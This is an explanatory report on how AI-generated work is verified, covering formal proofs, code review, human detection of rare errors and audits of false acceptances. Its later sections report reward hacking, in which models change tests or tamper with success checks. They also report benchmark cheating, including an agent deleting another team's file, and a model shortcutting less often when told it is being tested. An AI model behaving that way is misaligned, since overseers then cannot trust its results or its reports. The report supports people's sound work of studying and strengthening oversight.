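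The perfect scores come from favourable conditions. Every planted error was in a number that already had a correct recipe, and all the writers were Claude models. In early trials, PaperAnchor also failed when it ran out of time, looked for the paper in the wrong folder, or missed edits that the agent made through the command line. Each failure looked like a pass, so an approver needs a record showing that the check ran and how many numbers it covered.

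### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics and some software, a computer can perform a stronger check by verifying the reasoning itself. The author writes a statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from definitions, earlier results and a few basic assumptions called axioms, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

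Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proof checking suits AI systems well because any nonsense they invent does no harm: the checker will reject it, and they can try again. He would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code. People still have to read the statement being proved, the definitions it depends on, and the axioms, but not the proof.

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math used this method on the classification of finite simple groups, which has one of the longest proofs in mathematics. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists every finite simple group, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long, spread over more than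 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

The work exposed many small errors in the published articles and 34 problems that were more noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. The Lean version uses a different argument. Mathematicians had relied on the classification for decades, yet expert reading, which is about as good as full review gets, had left a serious error in the published record.

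Checking the statement is a much smaller job than reading the proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that the definitions needed to understand the statement take about 5,600 lines. At 150 lines an hour, the rate Fagan gave for inspecting systems software, a team could read those definitions in about 37 hours, while reading all 43.1 million lines would take about 287,000 hours.

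Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, a kind of sampling that feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. If a million random inputs cause no crash, the crash rate for such inputs is probably below three in a million, but an attacker needs only one bad input and will search for it deliberately.

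Claude completed proofs for 239 fuzz tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each proof shows that a test program will exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. They run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

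### Wrong and narrow statements

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Naskrecki warns in *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* that a successful check can therefore "certify the wrong theorem".

Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive whole numbers and $n$ is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the type for natural numbers, which includes zero. The formal statement is then false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

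That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A true statement that is too narrow is more dangerous. If the author had limited $n$ to multiples of four, a case Fermat could prove, the kernel would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think it covered every $n$.

The same reasoning applies to the classification. Buzzard wrote on Xena in November that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups in the AI-generated library that Axiom used. He considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one sporadic group accidentally described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a proof would not reveal a definition that is too loose, because letting in groups that don't belong would only make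 the theorem easier to prove.

Narrow statements are common. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. But Buzzard counts about 38 theorems, out of 290 with Lean code, for which the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, and its code covers only Corollary 5.4. Although OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, an approver who checked only whether a paper came with valid Lean code could accept all 38 as fully verified.

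Anthropic's proofs are narrow by design. A compression library that returned the wrong file every time without crashing would still satisfy the statement being proved. In the proofs, each program is also modeled as single-threaded and running on a model of a RISC-V processor. OpenNET notes that this leaves out problems with multiple threads, code loaded while a program runs, and faulty hardware. In one case, Claude proved the broader claim that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows the published standard.

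A specification, the formal statement of what a program should do, can also be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026), in a public dispute with the verification company Cryspen, reported that a specification in Cryspen's cryptography library calculated a different function from the official standard. The specification was for ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. According to Symbolic Software, the mistake had been there since the first version of the file in August 2024. A complete proof against this specification would only have shown that the code matched the wrong function.

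However, nobody had completed the proof. The developers had set their tools to accept that part without checking it, although the project's status page listed it as verified. If the code itself followed the standard, trying to prove it would have failed and exposed the mistake. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* acknowledges that parts of the library are still unverified and says its documentation records which properties the company has proved.

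People can test a specification against a known-good source as well as read it. In Anthropic's project, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal specification of how Python behaves. The known-good source for checking this specification was CPython, the standard version of Python. The interpreter and CPython gave the same result on 99.95 percent of 1.7 million random programs, and the remaining differences were known edge cases.

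Another safeguard is to have people approve the specification before the AI starts on the proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind when they verified security properties of the messaging app Signal. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then had to prove the approved version. The proof is 6.5 million lines long and depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Reading those 26,000 lines at Fagan's rate would take a team about 170 hours. Tolmach and Klaus (2026, *The proof is in the spec*), who work for a company that sells verification, also think the hard part has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and assumptions.

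The checking software can have bugs too. Lean's developers have fixed a bug in its kernel that could have let it accept an invalid proof. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes fuzz-testing a verified version of zlib and finding a memory error that the proof didn't cover. The error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

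Axioms are a simpler way to get a bad proof accepted. The kernel accepts an axiom without proof, so an AI system that can't prove a difficult step could add it as an axiom. Rute (2025) describes a proposal that would catch this. Anyone could paste a claimed solution to an open problem into an online editor and see whether it compiles, whether its author has changed the statement, and which axioms it assumes. An approval gate could run all three checks automatically, as long as someone has already approved the statement.

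For the largest proofs, even rerunning the kernel can be difficult. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof of 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at it, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

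## Experiments on how much reviewers catch

Somebody has to read most of the 280 other claims in the fund's report, because no filing or proof checker can settle them. The 80 percent detection rate in the fund's calculations is a guess. The real rate is hard to measure because nobody knows how many defects ordinary work contains. Researchers therefore plant defects, or use material whose defects were found later.

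### The origin of the 400-line limit

The often-repeated claim that code reviewers stop finding defects after 400 lines goes back to a 2006 study at Cisco that didn't measure detection rates. Shah (2026) repeats the claim in *Reviewing AI-Generated Code*, a guide from the software vendor Augment Code, writing that detection "drops to near zero past 400 lines reviewed at once".

Over 10 months, 50 Cisco developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product, completing 2,500 reviews that covered 3.2 million lines of code. They used a review tool from Smart Bear, whose founder, Jason Cohen, wrote the book that reported the results, according to Dr. Dobb's. The main measure in the company's summary for CM Crossroads is defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines. Density fell sharply when a review covered more than 200 lines, and Smart Bear recommended never reviewing more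 than 400 at once. But nobody planted defects or counted the ones that reviewers missed, so the share they caught is unknown.

Much of the fall in defect density may be arithmetic. In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley points out that the number of defects found per hour hardly depended on the size of the change. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour and spends an hour on each change finds 75 per 1,000 lines in a 200-line change and 15 per 1,000 in a 1,000-line change. More defects probably escape from the longer change, since each line gets a fifth of the time, but detection is still far above zero.

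The data support a warning about speed more strongly than one about length. When reviewers read more than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87 percent of cases. This is a correlation, and people may read faster when the code is simple and has few defects. The defect counts came from the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews, and in 61 percent of those, reviewers found no defects. The study had no control group.

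Another result from Cisco may matter more for AI-written code. In about 15 percent of reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and these reviews found very few defects. Smart Bear concluded that authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, but Conley suspects that the notes made reviewers less critical. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and saw reviewers arguing with the notes and asking about other parts of the code. The study doesn't report how often reviewers found defects in the annotated lines, which is what Conley wanted to know. An AI agent can attach a fluent explanation to every change, so it would be useful to know whether such notes make reviewers less critical.

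### Why people miss rare defects

Psychologists have much better measurements for a simpler task, finding a target in a picture. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images somewhat like those from an airport baggage scanner. Participants missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Psychologists call this increase in misses as targets become rarer the low-prevalence effect.

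If the same rates applied to AI drafts, better drafts would still mean fewer missed defects, but the number missed would fall by less than the defect rate. Of 1,000 drafts, 16 would go out with a defect at a 10 percent defect rate, and three would at a 1 percent rate. A tenfold drop in the defect rate would therefore reduce missed defects only about fivefold.

The effect would also make a common way of testing reviewers unreliable. A company might test its reviewers on a set of briefs, half of them wrong, and find that they catch 93 percent of the wrong ones. At that detection rate, it would need 321 clean briefs to rule out a 1 percent defect rate. If the reviewers catch only 70 percent when errors are rare, it would need 427.

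Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that many of these misses are slips of the finger. Their 20 participants looked for tools among toys, birds and other objects, in 1,400 pictures each. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer:

| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
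| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People had got used to answering "no" quickly, and often realised just after answering that they had seen a tool. Radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, so Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the rarity of tumours explains why radiologists miss them.

A later experiment in a hospital suggests that experts who take their time are affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1 percent of the mammograms they read in that period showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent.

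The two settings also differed in ways other than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in an experiment and that their answers would not affect any patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would make the result harder to explain without the low-prevalence effect. The radiologists also raised more false alarms in the laboratory, on 27 percent of healthy mammograms compared with 20 percent, although that difference could be due to chance.

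You would expect more false alarms and fewer misses if people changed how much evidence they need before they speak up. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift of this kind, but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other objects. Someone checking AI drafts might similarly notice an odd figure but let it go because odd figures have usually turned out to be right.

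Neither expertise nor time limits significantly changed the size of the shift. The result for time limits is hard to interpret because experiments with short limits may also use easier pictures. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Few of the experiments used targets that appeared less than 1 percent of the time, but detection can get much worse below that rate. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

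Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to be enough to stop them missing rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff had warned their participants against answering "no" automatically. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several other remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which areas they hadn't looked at.

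Adding more targets did help. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 percent of the scored pictures. They found more of these Ts when the researchers also gave them 50 extra pictures in which Ts were common and showed them the right answer after each one. Airport screeners already get something similar, since many countries require software that adds fake weapons to the X-ray images of real bags.

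A company could plant known errors in AI drafts in the same way, as long as it removes them before anyone uses the drafts. It would also learn how often its reviewers catch errors. But when Becker and colleagues had people search for two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in the extra pictures. Planting transposed digits may therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a misread contract.

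Feedback on ordinary work could make things worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where participants learned after each answer whether they were right, probably because the feedback mostly confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Reviewers get similar feedback when the drafts they approve keep turning out fine.

These experiments all used pictures, and reading a report is a different task. A wrong revenue figure looks just like a right one until somebody compares it with the filing. We therefore can't assume the percentages hold for reports or code, though expecting to find no errors very likely affects readers too.

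### People who check work with AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment in which GPT-4 made consultants less accurate on a task chosen to be hard for it, and the result is often read as an example of this bias. Consultants who had only GPT-4 were right 70.6 percent of the time, and those who also had an overview of how to prompt it were right only 60 percent of the time. This brief training apparently didn't teach them when to doubt GPT-4.

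Lijo points out that the consultants may not have over-trusted GPT-4. In an experiment, a wrong answer has little consequence for the participant, so checking lightly can be a reasonable choice. An experiment that varied the stakes, or told people how often the AI was wrong, could distinguish between the two explanations. People with AI don't always rush. In another trial that Lijo cites, physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and scored somewhat higher for their reasoning.

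AI can also influence what reviewers look for. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code using AI-written reviews. These drew the developers' attention to the issues the AI raised. The developers found more minor issues, but no more of the serious ones. They saved no time and were no more confident in their conclusions.

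So a person who starts from an AI's list of problems is not a fully independent second reviewer. Reading the work before opening the list would probably preserve more independence, though the person would repeat some of the AI's work.

### Lijo's experiment with a false error rate

Lijo used an AI reviewer instead of people in the kind of experiment that could separate over-trust from low stakes. Each brief gave nine figures, the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, from filings made after the models' training data was collected. A draft had either no error or one planted wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong period or company, or one with two digits swapped.

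The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5. It could look up one line of one company's statement at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. Its instructions counted a lookup as three minutes and an escaped error as 600, as in Lijo's example of the briefs, so the break-even error rate was again 4.5 percent. The experiment took 540 separate agent sessions. Lijo fixed the hypotheses and analysis after a pilot of 66 trials but did not register them outside his own repository.

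In one part of the experiment, the reviewer had a fixed number of lookups for each of 25 defective drafts. It caught 32 percent of the errors with one lookup, 48 percent with three, and all of them with nine. A single lookup caught about twice as many errors as a random one would have, so the reviewer had some ability to pick out suspicious figures.

In another part, the reviewer learned the true error rate and chose how much to check. In 96 percent of 120 reviews, it made either no lookups or nine, whereas Lijo's model had predicted that checking would increase gradually with the error rate. When 2 percent of drafts were wrong, the reviewer checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5 percent, it checked everything in about half of them, and from 10 percent upwards it always checked everything. The reviewer followed the arithmetic in its instructions and ignored the option of a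 quick partial check, which would have been slightly better at the low rates.

The main test used 40 drafts, 12 of which (30 percent) contained an error. A reviewer who knew this rate checked every figure and let no errors through. When the instructions gave the rate as 3 percent, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and made none in 29 of the 40 reviews. Nine of the finished briefs (22.5 percent) still had a wrong figure, so the detection rate had fallen from 100 percent to 25 percent.

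Using the time values in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost an average of 135 minutes to errors it missed. All of the harm came from checking less, because whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure.

In a third version, the instructions also told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. The reviewer still made seven fewer lookups than the one that had accurate information. Seven of the 40 briefs (17.5 percent) went out with a wrong figure, down from nine, a difference that could easily be chance. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the model wrote that the 3 percent figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

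If the error rate had been 3 percent, checking nothing would have been correct, since a full check takes 27 minutes and would have saved only 18 on average. The reviewer without a warning was therefore following its instructions, but with a false error rate. The warned reviewer had less excuse, because anyone who thought there was even a one in 17 chance that the true rate was 30 percent should have checked everything.

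Lijo cites two similar results. In one, AI judges stuck close to earlier scores even when told to disregard them. In the other, misleading background information caused AI code reviewers to miss defects, and removing it restored their performance after warnings had failed to. If an organisation isn't sure of an error rate, leaving it out of the instructions is probably better than including it with a caution.

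The experiment used one model on one kind of task, with the costs written into its instructions, and Lijo says it shows nothing directly about human reviewers. The model always corrected an error once it had looked at the right line, whereas the radiologists missed cancers in images they had examined. Human reviewers are also rarely told the exact error rate and costs. They form expectations from the drafts they have seen, and *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations from experience affect search differently from expectations that come from instructions. People might be less misled than Sonnet was by a falsely stated error rate of 3 percent, particularly after finding a few errors, or they might check less and also miss more errors in what they check.

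Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Lijo wanted to compare the two, but the smaller model that wrote the drafts, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. In a side comparison, having Haiku write the brief and Sonnet review it cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write it alone, and neither method let any errors through.

### Whether poor detection justifies dropping review

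Review may still be worthwhile even if reviewers miss a third of defects. Its value depends on how many defects would have escaped without it, which can't be worked out from the detection rate alone.

Suppose a program has 100 defects, and automatic tests catch 80 of them. Without a review, the other 20 escape. How much a reviewer who finds 30 of the 100 adds depends on how many of those 30 the tests missed. If the tests caught all 30, the review adds nothing. If the tests and the reviewer find defects independently, the reviewer catches six of the 20 that the tests missed, and 14 escape. If the reviewer's 30 include all 20, none escape.

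Code reviewers find many defects that tests can't. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews, and found that 75 percent had no effect on what the software visibly does. These defects made the code harder to understand or change, so running the program would not reveal them. The same figure could also support less reading, because a company that cares only about failures its users would notice gets much less out of review than the total number of defects suggests.

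### When a second reviewer helps

The other obvious response to a poor detection rate is to add a second reviewer. If two reviewers miss shares $P_1$ and $P_2$ of the defects, and their misses are unrelated, both of them miss $P_1 \times P_2$. If they tend to miss the same defects, the share can be as high as the smaller of $P_1$ and $P_2$. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, use these two extremes to work out what kind of errors people make. In between, a share $d$ of the defects may be impossible for either reviewer to find, while each reviewer misses a share $s$ of the others at random. Both then miss

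$$d + (1-d)s^2$$

The fund's report has 20 wrong claims, and a careful reader misses four of them. A second reader with the same detection rate costs another 33 hours:

| How the two readers' misses are related | Wrong claims both miss | Hours per extra error found |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.8 | 10 |
| Two errors that neither can find, other misses unrelated | 2.2 | 19 |
| Identical | 4 | Nothing found |

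Li and colleagues tested how random misses are by showing people the same pictures twice. With clear letters on a plain background, missing a target the first time barely predicted missing it the second time. With faint letters on a noisy background, people missed some of the same targets again. The same person looked both times, and two people might differ more in what they miss. By analogy, a second reader should catch slips of attention well but be much less useful for errors that are hard for everyone to see.

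*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* measured how many breast cancers radiologists found alone and in pairs. Eight radiologists worked in 28 different pairs and discussed the cases on which they disagreed. One radiologist found 63.9 percent of cancers on average, and a pair found 68.6 percent. A pair would have found 87 percent if the two radiologists' misses had been unrelated and their discussion had never dismissed a real cancer.

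Putting these numbers into the formula suggests that about 31 percent of the cancers were undetectable to both readers, and that each reader found about 93 percent of the rest. A third reader of the same kind would then raise the share found by less than half a percentage point. Some of the 31 percent may not have been visible at all, because the total includes cancers that appeared between screenings. By contrast, the 50 cancers that Evans and colleagues used were all visible, and each of the 15 missed in normal work was found by at least one of the six radiologists in the laboratory.

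A second reader helped more in other programmes. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* found that double reading raised detection from 87.8 to 94.8 percent among 28,636 women, removing more than half of the misses. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, four radiologists found an average of 77.5 percent of the abnormalities on lung scans when working alone and 90.8 percent with a radiographer's help. Average false alarms per scan nearly doubled, and the radiologist who did best alone gained less than one percentage point in detection.

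The choice of second reader matters a lot. In the study of 28 pairs, two breast specialists accounted for 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader found. For the fund, a lawyer who reads only the contracts might find just three of the 20 wrong claims, a detection rate of 15 percent. But if those three are among the four that the first reader missed, the lawyer is more useful than a second generalist who finds only the other 16.

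Repeated runs of the same AI model are often the least independent reviewers. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs that break a professional convention, such as an interest rate formula that uses the wrong kind of interpolation. An AI reviewer checked that function five times, and each time it raised the same irrelevant concern about sorting and declared the code correct. If each run had an independent 50 percent chance of catching the bug, all five would miss it only about 3 percent of the time. In another test, with four models from three families, detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the bug and the model, so using a different model sometimes helps. If none of the reviewers has the knowledge needed to catch a bug, someone has to supply it, for example in a written specification.

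A person and an AI may complement each other better. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several noted that the AI had read the authors' code and found problems there. One wrote of an error that would make the paper's core data wrong, "Human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out". The scientists didn't always confirm such findings themselves. One agreed with the AI without reading all of the code, and another used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to check the AI's criticism.

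## Audits of work that passed its checks but was wrong

Experiments with planted errors measure how well reviewers find mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To find the mistakes nobody thought of, people have to reopen work that has already passed and examine it more closely. Audits of this kind have turned up many false acceptances, which have four main causes:

- The check covers only part of what matters.
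- The reference is wrong or out of date.
- The producer and the checker share a mistaken assumption.
- Training or repeated attempts have optimized the producer to pass the check.

### Right numbers from the wrong calculation

*Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026) tests whether language models can write programs that simulate electricity grids. Each of its 2,000 tasks is a plain-English request, such as to disconnect a certain power line and report the lowest voltage on the grid. The model writes a program using pandapower, a simulation library, and a scorer compares the program's answer with that of a trusted reference program. Whole numbers must match exactly, and decimals must agree to within about 1 percent.

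The researchers, at the University of Exeter, then audited 610 programs whose answers had matched. Five automatic checks reran each program and tested whether:

1. it used the right grid and made the requested changes
2. it ran the right kind of calculation, and the calculation reached a solution
3. the results were physically plausible, with the power supplied equal to the power used plus losses
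4. it took its answer from the right place in the results
5. the answer came from the simulation and not from a number typed into the program

These checks flagged 332 programs. Two practising power engineers independently judged each one and agreed on 313. The researchers resolved the rest by rules fixed in advance, rerunning programs where that could settle the disagreement. They then tried to refute every remaining verdict of false acceptance and withdrew nine. A full review of the 278 unflagged programs found 14 more false acceptances. The researchers excluded 38 programs because the task itself was defective, and 143 of the other 572 (25 percent) were false acceptances.

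So only 75 percent of programs with a matching number were sound. Among those that also passed all five automatic checks, 95 percent were sound.

In one example from the audit, the task asks for a DC power flow, a simplified calculation that ignores losses and differences in voltage. The program calls pandapower's general power-flow function, `runpp`, with the option `method='dc'`. Pandapower has a separate function for DC calculations and silently ignores this option, so the program runs a full AC calculation even though the code looks right. The two calculations give similar answers on many grids. If the DC answer is 60.0 megawatts, the scorer accepts anything from about 59.4 to 60.6, so an AC answer of 60.4 passes. The second automatic check catches the error because it records which calculation ran.

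Anyone comparing the AC result with an earlier DC study would be misled, and on a heavily loaded grid the same program could give a very different answer. Some engineers might still not mind, since an AC calculation is usually more accurate. The audit also counted programs that skipped a requested change, even if the change would not have affected the number. The 25 percent is therefore the share of programs that did something other than what was requested. Such departures matter more in a program that someone will use again than in one written to answer a single question with a known answer.

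The figure also depends on the mix of models. The sample included many programs from small models and 150 written with a weaker method. The researchers' full method gives the model relevant documentation before it starts. For open-weight models using that method, the estimated rate is 18.5 percent, ranging from 45 percent for the smallest models to 15 percent for the most capable group. Four commercial models had a rate of about 13 percent, based on only 53 programs. The newest models would probably do better.

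The documentation seems to have helped a lot. In 170 pairs of programs, the same model got a matching number on the same task under both methods. Among these pairs, 12 percent of the programs written with the full method were false acceptances, compared with 34 percent of those written when the model received only error messages.

### Patches that pass the tests but that maintainers reject

Code that nobody wants to merge can still pass its tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, the model sees the codebase and a description of the issue, and writes a patch. A grader then runs tests that failed before the issue was fixed, along with older tests that should still pass.

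For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know which patches came from people. They accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so METR treated 68 percent as a perfect score. A model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent.

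Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment.

The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they were badly written (for example, too long or inconsistent with the project's standards), broke other code in the project, or didn't fix the issue. Tests can detect few style problems, but they should catch broken code and failed fixes, so these tests were incomplete. The tests rarely failed a valid patch. In a smaller review of patches that had failed the tests, METR found a valid one for only one of 27 issues.

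Maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had once accepted, which shows how much their decisions vary. Dividing by the 68 percent acceptance rate for human patches corrects for this only if maintainers are equally strict with good AI patches and good human ones. The agents also had one attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and doesn't treat the result as a limit on what AI can do.

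The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR's *Notes* list no repeat of the study with newer models, so the current rejection rate could be much lower. Larger changes seem harder, though. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), the human solutions to the 18 tasks averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 lines in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38 percent of the 18 tasks, but METR reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none that a project could merge unchanged.

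### Faulty references and faulty tests

The 38 programs that Wu, Wang and Fan set aside had each matched the reference answer to an unclear question. Some questions lacked information needed to settle the answer, and others had several reasonable readings with different answers, so a match was weak evidence that the program did what the user wanted.

References can also go out of date. If the company the investment fund wants to buy has restated its 2025 revenue, a report that copies the old figure will still match the original filing. The checking program will find no error until someone replaces that filing with the restated one.

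Opinions differ on how much such faults matter in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI describes the benchmark's error rate as relatively low. But Tessl, a software vendor, reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 that poorly designed tests and contamination (models having seen the answers in training) now limit the benchmark's use for measuring progress. Both could be right, because the same error rate matters more as models improve. If 5 percent of the tasks are faulty, that hardly matters while models fail half of them, but once a model solves nearly all the sound tasks, faulty ones may account for most of its remaining failures.

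Mohl and colleagues searched their agent transcripts for four kinds of benchmark flaw: answers the agent could find, tasks it could pass by guessing, tools that broke, and instructions that left the answer format unclear. The first two let bad work pass, and the last two make good work fail.

Mohl and colleagues confirmed problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people reading random transcripts would probably have missed. Five people graded the severity of each flaw from 0 to 3, where only a 3 meant that it affected whether agents passed. Mohl and colleagues also cite an audit of 6,390 transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute, in which one model had refused about 30 percent of its tasks by submitting the refusal as an answer. Someone who saw only the model's score would have mistaken this for a lack of ability.

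### When code and tests share a mistake

A program can pass a test because both contain the same error, which is a particular risk when one model writes both. Suppose a company charges a late fee after 30 business days, but its instructions to the model say "30 days". The model assumes calendar days, so it writes a program that charges the fee on day 31 and a test that checks for the fee on that day. The program passes, and more tests based on the same reading would not reveal the error.

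In the power-flow example, the mistaken assumption is about how pandapower works. If the model tested its program by comparing the result with another call to `runpp(method='dc')`, the two numbers would agree to the last digit. A formal proof has a similar weakness if the model that writes it also misstates the theorem.

Suppose 10 percent of programs are based on a misreading of the request, and tests catch the mistake unless their author misread the request in the same way. If a separate tester makes the same mistake one time in ten, 1 percent of all programs pass with it. If the model writes its own tests and repeats its misreading nine times in ten, 9 percent pass. Running more tests changes neither figure, because all of an author's tests follow from a single reading of the request.

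### Producers optimized to pass

An agent that keeps trying until it passes will find the weaknesses of a check even if it isn't looking for them. Suppose a check wrongly passes 5 percent of bad attempts. An agent that can't do the task but can submit 20 independent attempts has a 64 percent chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) of getting at least one accepted.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model during training for results that score well, can have a similar effect. If a wrong solution passes the test, training makes the model more likely to produce solutions like it. Researchers use the term reward hacking for getting a high score without doing the intended task. In coding, a model might change the tests or write a program that only returns the expected answers. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that leading models reward hack spontaneously,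 and lists eight kinds of recurring flaws that make benchmarks exploitable.

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that measures success. The models took these shortcuts in 0 to 13.9 percent of cases. Of two related DeepSeek models given identical tasks, the one that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning took shortcuts substantially more often, which suggests that reinforcement learning plays a part.

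Newer models still differ widely in how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using, and a check that measured only free space would have passed the work.

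These rates come from scenarios designed to tempt the models, so they don't show how often ordinary work contains a hidden shortcut. They could also be too low if models behave better when they think they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment on this with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In one environment, the model took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when its instructions began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57 and 53 percent). The author calls the results very tentative.

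### Why a larger sample doesn't help

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct the error from using the same faulty check on every item. If an approver reran the numerical comparison on all 610 programs from the power-system audit, every one would pass. Using the standard formula for samples with no failures, the approver could then claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.5 percent of such programs are defective, even though the engineers found that a quarter of them were.

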